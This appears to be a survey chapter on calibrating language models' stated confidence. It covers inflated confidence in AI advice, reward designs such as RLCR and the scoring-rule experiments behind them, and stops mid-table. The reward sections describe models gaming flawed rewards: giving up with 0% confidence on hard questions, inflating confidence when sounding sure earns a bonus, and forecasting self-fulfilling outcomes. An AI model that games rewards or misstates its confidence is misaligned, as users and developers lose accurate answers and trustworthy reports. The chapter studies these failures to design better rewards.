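If people respond too weakly to accurate probabilities, a developer could exaggerate the probabilities to compensate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that this can work. Participants answered yes/no questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcasm and people's incomes, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The "AI" advice was really the average of earlier participants' answers, and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

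People changed their answers after only about half of the advice. The researchers fitted a model of this behaviour and used it to choose a new confidence for each piece of advice:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β,

where log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and p is the confidence in the recommended answer. The formula never changes which answer the advice recommends. A positive β sets a minimum confidence, so with β = 1, even advice that is barely better than a coin toss appears with about 73% confidence.

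The researchers recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. When they repeated the experiment on two tasks, with 50 British participants for each, the exaggerated advice raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

The advice was correct for about 90% of the paintings, while people without advice were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. Exaggerating the model's confidence could be harmful if the user knew more than the model. The participants also got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't learn that the advice was overconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not currently suitable for practical use.

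Assistants A and C show why one exaggerated number can't suit everyone. Both are right 70% of the time, but A's stated confidence is 90% and C's is 70%. Suppose one user would do best to rely on answers above 60% confidence but is too cautious and relies only on those above 80%. This user checks all of C's answers and gains nothing, but relies on A's and gains 0.10 per question, because A's exaggeration offsets the excess caution. Another user is right to require 80% and takes the stated confidence at face value. This user also gains nothing from C, but is misled into relying on A and loses 0.10 per question.

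The Weather Channel offers a real example of shaded probabilities. Bickel and Kim checked its forecasts in 2008 and found that its low probabilities of rain were too high. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only about 5% of the time. A common explanation is that people resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine.

These forecasts would mislead anyone with a cost-loss ratio between 0.05 and 0.20 who took them at face value. Someone with a ratio of 0.1 would pay 0.10L for protection on each such day, even though doing nothing would cost 0.05L on average. The exaggeration could help someone who should act at 4% but ignores any probability below 20%, like the students who waited too long to salt the roads. The company could not know which kind of user was reading the forecast. An exaggeration that reduces complaints may protect the forecaster's reputation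 without improving users' decisions.

Users may also learn to discount exaggerated numbers. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people can recalibrate an AI's stated confidence through repeated experience. It models them as updating both their baseline trust and their sensitivity to differences in stated confidence after each trial. Once users make this correction, the exaggeration no longer influences them, and if they then switch to a well-calibrated model, they may also distrust it when it reports 90% confidence.

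Users can't always learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. If a model gives 90% confidence both to a group of answers that are right 70% of the time and to a group that are right 90% of the time, users can learn the average accuracy from experience, but not which answers are less reliable. People who use a chatbot only occasionally, or never find out whether its answers were right, have little chance to learn at all.

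Present evidence favours keeping the stated confidence accurate and helping users in other ways. For example, an interface could have users rate how serious an error would be, then recommend checking the answer when the confidence is too low for that user. Two users could then get different recommendations for the same stated confidence. This is still a proposal, but it has some support from LeClerc's false-alarm experiment, in which adding probabilities to the recommendations improved decisions.

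### An experiment that could settle the question

To settle the dispute, researchers could show three groups of people the same chatbot answers. One group would see accurate confidence, another would see exaggerated confidence, and the third would see accurate confidence with a recommendation based on their own costs. Participants would pay to check answers and lose money for relying on wrong ones. The researchers would need to vary these costs so that some people should rely on an answer at 50% confidence and others only at 95%. They would also need to use data from other people to choose how to exaggerate the confidence, and to include questions on which participants have information the model lacks.

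The experiment should last long enough for people to learn from their mistakes, and only some participants should receive feedback. At the end, everyone could switch to an accurate model that they had not used before, to test whether the exaggeration had damaged their trust. Exaggeration would be justified if it raised average gains above those of both other groups, if the increase lasted after people had received feedback, and if it did not leave strict users worse off. If it helped only people who received no feedback, or only those with low thresholds, developers should keep the number accurate. The same test would suit models that developers train with a simulated listener, since the listener is also based on an assumption about how real users respond.

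## Which training rewards make truthful confidence the best policy?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each question, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so a lucky guess stated with 99% confidence gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, even when they had been well calibrated before it.

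A proper scoring rule alone is not a sufficient replacement, because it rewards truthful confidence only for a fixed answer, and a language model also chooses its answer. The reward must therefore be highest when the model gives the answer it is most likely to get right and states its true chance of being right.

### Correctness minus the squared confidence error

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". Each answer earns

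reward = y − (p − y)²,

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over many questions, this is accuracy minus the Brier score, which equals twice the average gain of users with evenly spread thresholds.

A right answer earns 2p − p² and a wrong one earns −p². If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p² = q² − (p − q)².

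The second term penalizes misstated confidence. It is zero when p = q, leaving an expected reward of q². Because q² rises with q, the model also does best to give its most likely answer. Suppose a model's information supports a 60% chance that Australia's capital is Canberra and a 30% chance that it is Sydney. "Canberra, 60%" has an expected reward of 0.36, "Canberra, 90%" has 0.27, and "Sydney, 30%" has 0.09.

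Damani and colleagues prove both properties. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reward, with its sign reversed, as a strictly proper loss for reporting the most likely answer together with its probability.

The theorem identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The incentive to improve is also weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. Under the right-or-wrong reward, either improvement adds 0.05.

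### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

Suppose a developer wants to emphasize calibration and doubles the squared error. The expected reward for a truthful model becomes

q − 2q(1 − q) = q(2q − 1),

which is negative whenever q is below 1/2. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly 0. On any question where its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right, the model therefore earns more by writing nonsense and giving it no confidence. If the developer multiplies the squared error by k, this happens whenever q is below 1 − 1/k, so the largest safe multiplier is 1.

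With the doubled penalty, Assistant B's answers at 90% confidence get an average reward of 0.72 and its answers at 30% get −0.12, for an overall average of 0.30. If B instead gave nonsense answers at 0% confidence to the second group of questions, its average reward would rise to 0.36, but its accuracy would fall from 0.60 to 0.45, so users would lose 15 right answers per 100 questions. The developer would also lose, because a model that stops attempting hard questions gets no practice at them.

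The logarithmic score causes the same problem when a developer adds it to the reward for correctness. A right answer then earns 1 + ln p and a wrong one earns ln(1 − p), so the expected reward with truthful confidence is

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

This is negative when q is below about 0.65. A larger bonus for correctness lowers the break-even point but can't remove it. With a bonus of 5 instead of 1, giving up is still the better strategy when q is below about 0.02.

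If a proper score is the only reward, the model does better by giving up on every question it isn't certain to get right, because an answer that is sure to be wrong earns a perfect score when the model gives it 0% confidence.

### Rewards that can't be exploited this way

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give general conditions for avoiding the problem. Let f(p) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence p, and g(p) the reward for a wrong one. They require three properties:

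- As p rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- For every q, stating p = q gives the best expected reward.
- The expected reward of a truthful model never falls as q rises.

The first property follows from the second. The third, which Tan and colleagues call "best effort", is the one that the doubled penalty violates.

A short calculation turns best effort into a simple test. The expected reward is qf(p) + (1 − q)g(p). If p = q is the best statement, the derivative with respect to p must be zero there:

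qf′(q) + (1 − q)g′(q) = 0.

Now let V(q) = qf(q) + (1 − q)g(q), the expected reward of a truthful model. Its derivative is

V′(q) = f(q) − g(q) + [qf′(q) + (1 − q)g′(q)] = f(q) − g(q),

because the bracket is zero. More accurate answers therefore never reduce the reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same stated confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises, the gap between them is smallest at 0% confidence, and a developer only has to check it there.

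| Reward | Right answer at 0% | Wrong answer at 0% | Giving up pays when q is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | never |
| RLCR | 0 | 0 | never |
| RLCR with squared error doubled | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −∞ | 0 | about 65% |
| Brier score alone (as a reward) | −1 | 0 | 100% |

Rewards based on confidence targets (1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one) always pass. Suppose the grader applies every target from 0 to 1, with weight w(t), and treats the model as answering wherever its stated confidence is above the target. The total rewards are

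f(p) = ∫ w(t) dt from 0 to p

g(p) = −∫ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt from 0 to p.

Raising the stated confidence slightly above p adds one more target, where answering has an expected score of (q − p)/(1 − p). This is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so stating confidence truthfully is best. At 0% confidence no targets count, so right and wrong answers both earn 0, which satisfies the test.

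Tan and colleagues also prove the converse for smooth rewards. Every reward that meets their conditions is a weighted sum of confidence targets, plus one fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. RLCR uses the weight 2(1 − t), and a constant weight of 1 gives the Behavioral Alignment Score of Wu and colleagues. The right-or-wrong reward has a weight of zero and a fixed amount of 1 for right answers, so the model has no incentive to answer wrongly or to report its confidence truthfully.

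Sometimes a developer does want the model to give up, because a poor guess would do more harm than no answer. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a level s and subtracting f(s) from the reward for right answers and g(s) from the reward for wrong ones. With RLCR, however, a truthful model gets more from trying than from giving up only when q is above 2s, because its expected reward for trying is (q − s)² and the reward for a certain failure is s². A developer who wanted the model to answer only when q is above 25% would have to set s to 12.5%.

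### Giving up in practice

Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It began producing empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. When they applied the reward only to the text about confidence, not the answer, accuracy stayed at 62%.

They also tested the logarithmic score with a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could reply "−1" with 0% confidence if it was unsure. When the reward was correctness plus the logarithmic score, the model replied "−1" nearly every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. With RLCR, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

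On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, Damani and colleagues saw no sign that the model trained with the logarithmic score gave up. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But they had removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the training questions and not from these test questions, so they might have missed a model that gave up only when information was missing.

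Tan and colleagues separated those cases. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, on a version of HotpotQA that kept both necessary paragraphs in the easy questions, one in the medium questions and none in the hard ones. The table gives the model's accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
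| RLCR with squared error doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Training with the doubled penalty produced 16% fewer right answers to easy questions than training with the right-or-wrong reward, 45% fewer to medium questions and 54% fewer to hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, because giving up is most often the better-rewarded choice on questions the model would probably get wrong. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss this behaviour if gains on easy questions offset the losses on hard ones.

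The effect varied greatly between datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy to less than 0.1%. On BigMath, an easier set on average, the doubled penalty made almost no difference, and the logarithmic score lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 5.6 percentage points, depending on difficulty. On the ordinary version of HotpotQA, neither reduced it by more than about one point.

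The model learned to give up on the two datasets where right-or-wrong training left overall accuracy below 50%, but hardly did so on the two where accuracy reached about two thirds. This roughly fits the break-even points of 50% and 65%, but they can't be the full explanation, because the model got only about 32% of BigMath's hard questions right and still kept trying under the doubled penalty. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will discover the exploit.

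A logarithmic reward can be safe if the developer limits it. Tan and colleagues gave the logarithmic score a weight of about 0.19 and set the lowest confidence the model could state at about 0.5%. With those limits, the model never earns more reward by giving up, and accuracy stayed close to that of training that rewards only correct answers.

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

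Rewards that make truthful confidence the best policy can still differ in how they penalize misstated confidence. RLCR penalizes an error of 20 points by 0.04 in either direction. Under the Behavioral Alignment Score, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.130 by stating 90% but only 0.047 by stating 50%, so a model that can't judge its chances exactly does better to err on the low side.

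Tan and colleagues construct two families of rewards around RLCR, called Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k. The rewards differ in how they weight users, where a user with threshold t gains 1 − t by relying on a right answer and loses t by relying on a wrong one. RLCR gives every threshold the same weight. Overconfidence-k gives more weight to low thresholds, in proportion to 1/(1/k + t), and Underconfidence-k gives more to high ones, in proportion to 1/(1/k + 1 − t). As k grows, Overconfidence-k approaches the right-or-wrong reward and Underconfidence-k approaches the Behavioral Alignment Score.

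The training rewards mostly affected confidence as expected. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 percentage points after right-or-wrong training, 18 with Overconfidence-1000, 4 with Overconfidence-4 and 2 with RLCR. With Underconfidence-4, it was 4 points below accuracy. The exception was the Behavioral Alignment Score, which should have produced the lowest confidence of all but left it half a point above accuracy.

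A reward that favours caution may lower accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems was 33%, 23% and 29% with the Behavioral Alignment Score, compared with 51%, 38% and 40% with RLCR. In theory, a model can't gain by deliberately failing under either reward, so the theory doesn't predict this difference. One possible reason is that the Behavioral Alignment Score rewards progress on difficult problems less. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, a truthful model receives an average of 0.09 under the Behavioral Alignment Score and 0.16 under RLCR. The fall did not occur on BigMath, so it may also reflect the instability of a single training run.

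### Bonuses for sounding sure

A reward that makes truthful confidence the best policy can stop doing so if the developer combines it with another that favours confidence. Companies also train chatbots on human ratings, and raters may prefer answers that sound sure. Steyvers and colleagues did not study raters, but they found that people had more confidence in such answers, which makes this preference plausible.

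Suppose this preference adds a bonus of b times the stated confidence to the RLCR reward. The expected reward is then

2qp − p² + bp,

and its derivative, 2q − 2p + b, is zero at

p = q + b/2.

The model now does best to state a confidence of q + b/2, up to the limit of 100%. With a bonus of 0.4, it should state 90% when its answer has a 70% chance of being right, as Assistant A does, and 20% when its answer is certainly wrong. Any bonus that rises smoothly with stated confidence rewards some overstatement, because a small enough overstatement adds less to the squared penalty than to the bonus.

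The model still does best to give its most likely answer, because its maximum expected reward rises with q both below the limit, where it equals (q + b/2)², and above it. The bonus therefore distorts the model's confidence without lowering its accuracy, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the distortion.

If the bonus were known and the same for every answer, a developer could subtract b/2 from the stated confidence, except at the top of the scale. With a bonus of 0.4, the model maximizes its reward by stating 100% for every answer with at least an 80% chance of being right, so a strict user could no longer tell an 80% answer from a 99% one. Doubling the whole RLCR reward would halve the distortion. Doubling only the squared error would do the same, but the model would again get more reward for giving up on hard questions than for trying to answer them.

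### When the stated probability changes the outcome

The theory of proper scoring rules also assumes that stating a probability doesn't change it. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The assumption fails for a published forecast of a bank run, because the forecast may cause customers to withdraw their money.

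Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the bank as an example. If a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run remain accurate after customers read them. Oesterheld and colleagues call these forecasts fixed points and treat them as the standard of honesty. But none of them gets the best expected Brier score (lower is better). Forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.09, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.054, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and so makes the outcome easier to predict. An AI that minimized only its expected Brier score would therefore forecast a run with 100% confidence, even though an honest forecast of 10% would have kept the chance of a run at 10%.

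Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score, can reward an untrue forecast, even when only one honest forecast exists and events respond only weakly to the forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, which used a rule equivalent to Brier's, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating events, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model.

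For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a proper rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as the designer wants, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But the rule must penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than at others, so a model trained on it might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and an honest one arbitrarily small.

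A better remedy changes what the training optimizes. The developer holds the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, lets events respond to the new forecast, and repeats. Training then doesn't reward the model for making events more predictable, and under suitable conditions the forecast settles at an honest value. In the bank example, it would settle at 10% if it started below 60% and at 90% if it started above. Both forecasts would be true, but the starting point would determine whether the bank was likely to survive.

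A chatbot's stated confidence can affect whether a grader marks an answer right, even though it doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Suppose the grader is slightly swayed by confidence, so that the chance of a favourable mark is q + 0.1p, where p is the stated confidence and q is the chance when that confidence is zero. Under RLCR, a model with q = 0.6 would then do best to state 75%, although the grader would mark only 67.5% of such answers right. Developers can prevent this by hiding the confidence from the grader. Damani and colleagues used automatic matching to grade answers in training. In some of their later tests, a language model judged the answers, and it saw only the question, the reference answer and the model's final answer.

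## How well do models trained on scoring rules report their confidence?

Training on a scoring rule makes a model's stated confidence much better calibrated on the kinds of questions it trained on, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Resolution also improves, but the amount varies widely. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, stated confidence improves too, but it is often still too unreliable to take literally.

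Most of the experiments measure calibration by ECE and resolution by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for Assistants A and C, which each give every answer the same confidence, and 0.81 for B. Unlike resolution in Murphy's decomposition, AUROC depends on whether the higher confidence goes to the answers that are more often right, so it would fall to 0.19 if B swapped its labels.

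### RLCR on facts and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They trained one copy with RLCR, whose reward is correctness minus the squared confidence error, and another with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the ordinary reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

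Most of this gain was in calibration. The model with ordinary training had a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Giving every answer a confidence of 63% would have lowered the Brier score to 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23 without further training. RLCR scored 0.21, so this relabelling could have provided about 0.14 of the 0.16 improvement. The other 0.02 came from better separation of right and wrong answers, for which RLCR had an AUROC of 0.69.

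The researchers also tested both models on six other question sets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science. Ordinary training worsened ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR reduced it to 0.21, which is still about as bad as Assistant A's.

How much RLCR improves calibration depends on the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for ordinary training. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

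In a separate experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR again matched ordinary training in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Confidence reports improved further when, before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 500 solutions with comments by the larger model DeepSeek-R1 on their uncertain steps. With this warm-up, ECE on mathematics fell to 0.08 and AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78.

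On five unfamiliar datasets, the warm-up variant was the best calibrated model but answered only 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The researchers read its replies and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. When they added a line to the prompt warning against arbitrary numbers on non-mathematical questions, accuracy rose to 49.8%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a formatting habit that a check of calibration alone would have missed. The researchers think the model picked up this habit during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

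### The reward or the reasoning?

RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a number. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by adding or removing the analysis when they tested the HotpotQA models.

| Training reward | Analysis | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
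| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Right or wrong | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Right or wrong | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward affects calibration far more than the analysis does. Changing the reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA by 0.28 without any analysis, while asking the ordinary model for an analysis lowered it by only 0.03. The analysis also more than doubled the length of RLCR's replies, so a developer who needs short replies could leave it out and keep most of the benefit. However, the RLCR model had practised the analysis throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if it had never written one.

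### Training the number and leaving the answer alone

A developer can also fix the answer and train only the confidence, which makes a proper score safe as the only reward.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions using the logarithmic score. The model answers a question, then rates its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers capped the two extremes to avoid infinite penalties. Training lowered ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

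This gain in resolution is much larger than RLCR's on HotpotQA, but the tasks differ. It may be easier to judge whether a model remembers a fact than whether it has combined several paragraphs correctly.

Calibration and resolution did not always improve together. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the same training produced an even higher AUROC, 0.91, but left ECE at 0.148. That model's confidence scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones very well, and a developer could recalibrate them afterwards.

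Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler calculation. When a model is about to write its confidence, it has a probability for each number from 0 to 100. Let q_i be the probability that it writes i, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is

Σ q_i (y − i/100)²,

which is the Brier score the model can expect from its own choice of number. Suppose it is equally likely to write 90 or 30 and the answer is wrong. The loss is then 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.45, and training shifts probability from 90 towards 30. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

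The method needed only 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors. With Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04. AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.74, so nearly all of the improvement was in calibration. With Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell less, from 0.63 to 0.42.

### Models that start out too sure

The confidence a model tends to state before training may explain some of the weaker results. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled replies from three open models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces, so a model that says 95% in 99 replies out of 100 gets almost no feedback on any other number. Wang and colleagues prove that as a model states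 other numbers less often, the push away from its usual number shrinks proportionally.

The same mathematics applies to ConfTuner. Its loss covers all the numbers at once but adjusts each one in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. This may partly explain the poor result with Qwen2.5-7B, since Ghosh and colleagues found that most numerical replies from Qwen2.5 models were 90 or higher. It doesn't always prevent good calibration, because RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03 from another version of the same model.

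Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to report a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of right answers to that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 35 times out of 50, its right answers get a target of 85% and its wrong ones 35%. Across all 50 answers, the targets average 70%, the true success rate. Training uses equal numbers of examples at each target. The model learns only the confidence from wrong answers, so that it doesn't copy the faulty reasoning.

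The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B, which they trained on mathematics. On eight sets of mathematics problems, RLCR had an ECE of 0.145 on its own and 0.086 after CalibSFT. On eight sets of general questions, its ECE was 0.312 on its own and 0.182 after CalibSFT. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the general questions. CalibSFT also improved both measures for four other reinforcement-learning methods, so the benefit doesn't depend on RLCR's reward.

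CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut ECE on the general questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower confidence, but it had become worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

In Wang and colleagues' final tests on mathematics, AUROC was 0.82 with RLCR, 0.73 with ordinary training and 0.72 with neither. These results suggest that RLCR alone improves resolution, though Wang and colleagues argue that it improves only calibration because AUROC did not rise during the training run they monitored.

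### Choosing between fixed options

In tasks such as content moderation, a system may use the probability of the model's chosen label ("safe" or "unsafe") as its confidence, instead of asking the model for a number. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) found that this probability is nearly useless when the model reasons before choosing a label. Three Qwen3 models gave the chosen label a probability above 0.99 in between 95% and almost 100% of sampled replies.

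To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite label. The model switched labels in at least 92% of cases and was still almost certain. When it writes the label, the model is only copying the conclusion of its reasoning, so the label's probability reflects how clear that conclusion is rather than how likely the conclusion is to be true.

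The training method adjusts the label's probability directly. The target is 100% for the chosen label after a correct decision and an equal probability for every option after a wrong one. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 3 to 8 percentage points in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, with similar accuracy.

The method is not a proper scoring rule, however. If a decision has probability q of being right and there are K options, the average target for the chosen label is

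q + (1 − q)/K.

When a model has a 70% chance of being right on a question with two options, training aims for a reported confidence of 85%. This built-in overconfidence is greatest when there are few options. Models given plain supervised training on the correct labels, without any reasoning, were better calibrated on both datasets used for training, but slightly less accurate in most cases.

### Training a model to abstain at a chosen target

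A user with a known threshold may only need the model to decline when its chance of being right is below that threshold, without reporting a number. The simplest way to train this is to give a fixed reward for abstaining. Damani and colleagues did so on HotpotQA, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then asked the model for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, hardly better than after ordinary training. The reward had taught it only to judge whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%.

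Rewarding abstention can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studies answers based on retrieved documents, therefore adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question according to how well the model answers it.

A fixed reward suits only one confidence threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained a separate model for each penalty and argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve them all. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to train a single model by putting a different confidence target in each prompt and setting the penalty to match. The model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and it declined questions even when mistakes carried no penalty.

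*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces this failure to how GRPO, the usual training algorithm, scales rewards. GRPO takes several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. At a target of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the scaling leaves them unchanged. At a target of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9. Subtracting their average of −4 gives 5 and −5, and dividing by their standard deviation of 5 gives 1 and −1 again, which erases the difference between the mild penalty and the severe one.

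The paper's own method, RLEC, drops the division. Without it, the largest penalties would dominate training, so RLEC gradually shrinks the rewards at high targets. By the end of training, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, which are the gains and losses of a user with threshold t. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-4B declined 49% of questions instead of 19%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, well short of the 90% requested.

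The paper's test score is the average gain per question for users with thresholds from 0 to 0.9, over eight benchmarks combined. It measures usefulness directly because the final rewards match users' payoffs.

| Model | Ordinary training | RLCR | RLEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |

Both methods made the models more useful, and neither was better at both model sizes. But on the obscure facts of SimpleQA-Verified, the average gain was negative for every method at both sizes, so users would have done better to look everything up. The larger model with RLEC got about 8% of those questions right when it had to answer. Its answers fell short of the target accuracy by 0.368 on average, and a model that ignored the target would have fallen short by about 0.375. RLEC spared users some wrong answers by making the model decline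 many of these questions, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable.

### Rewarding the effect on a listener or reader

All these methods score a number or a decision to answer. Two earlier projects rewarded the model for how its words affected someone else. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal used a second model as a listener. The listener judged from the wording how confident the speaker was and accepted or rejected the answer. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, so the model could convey doubt through hedging, tone or detail as well as through numbers. In a test with people, the training reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted by 47% without reducing the number of right answers they accepted.

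Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, studied longer texts, in which some claims are more certain than others. Their model wrote a paragraph on a topic and included how likely particular claims were. A simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to the answers to a related question that the model had not seen. The model's reward was a proper score of those probabilities. A paragraph is therefore good if it helps a reader forecast well, which is close to Murphy's idea of value.

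Later work mostly returned to scoring the stated confidence number, which takes less compute and doesn't require a realistic listener. Li and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B with LACIE and compared it with ConfTuner. Across five datasets, average ECE was 0.239 with LACIE and 0.108 with ConfTuner. They attribute LACIE's weakness to the fact that it relies on another model's judgement of how confident an answer sounds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LACIE because it tests only the stated number, while LACIE trains everything a listener might notice.

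For longer texts, Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to do without a reader. Their model states a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, and during training only a combination of these numbers is scored against the final answer. Multiplying the numbers gave poor confidence estimates for individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, so a wrong solution can get a suitably low product even though every step has fairly high confidence. Using the lowest number instead encourages the model to identify its weakest step. With this rule, AUROC for individual steps was 0.79, compared with 0.62 before training.

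### How far the gains carry over

The table gives ECE and AUROC before and after each kind of training. In the first four rows, "before" means the same model after ordinary right-or-wrong training, and in the rest it means the model without any of this training. Results on new questions are averages over the datasets in each test.

| Method and training questions | Model | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, new | AUROC, new |
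| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
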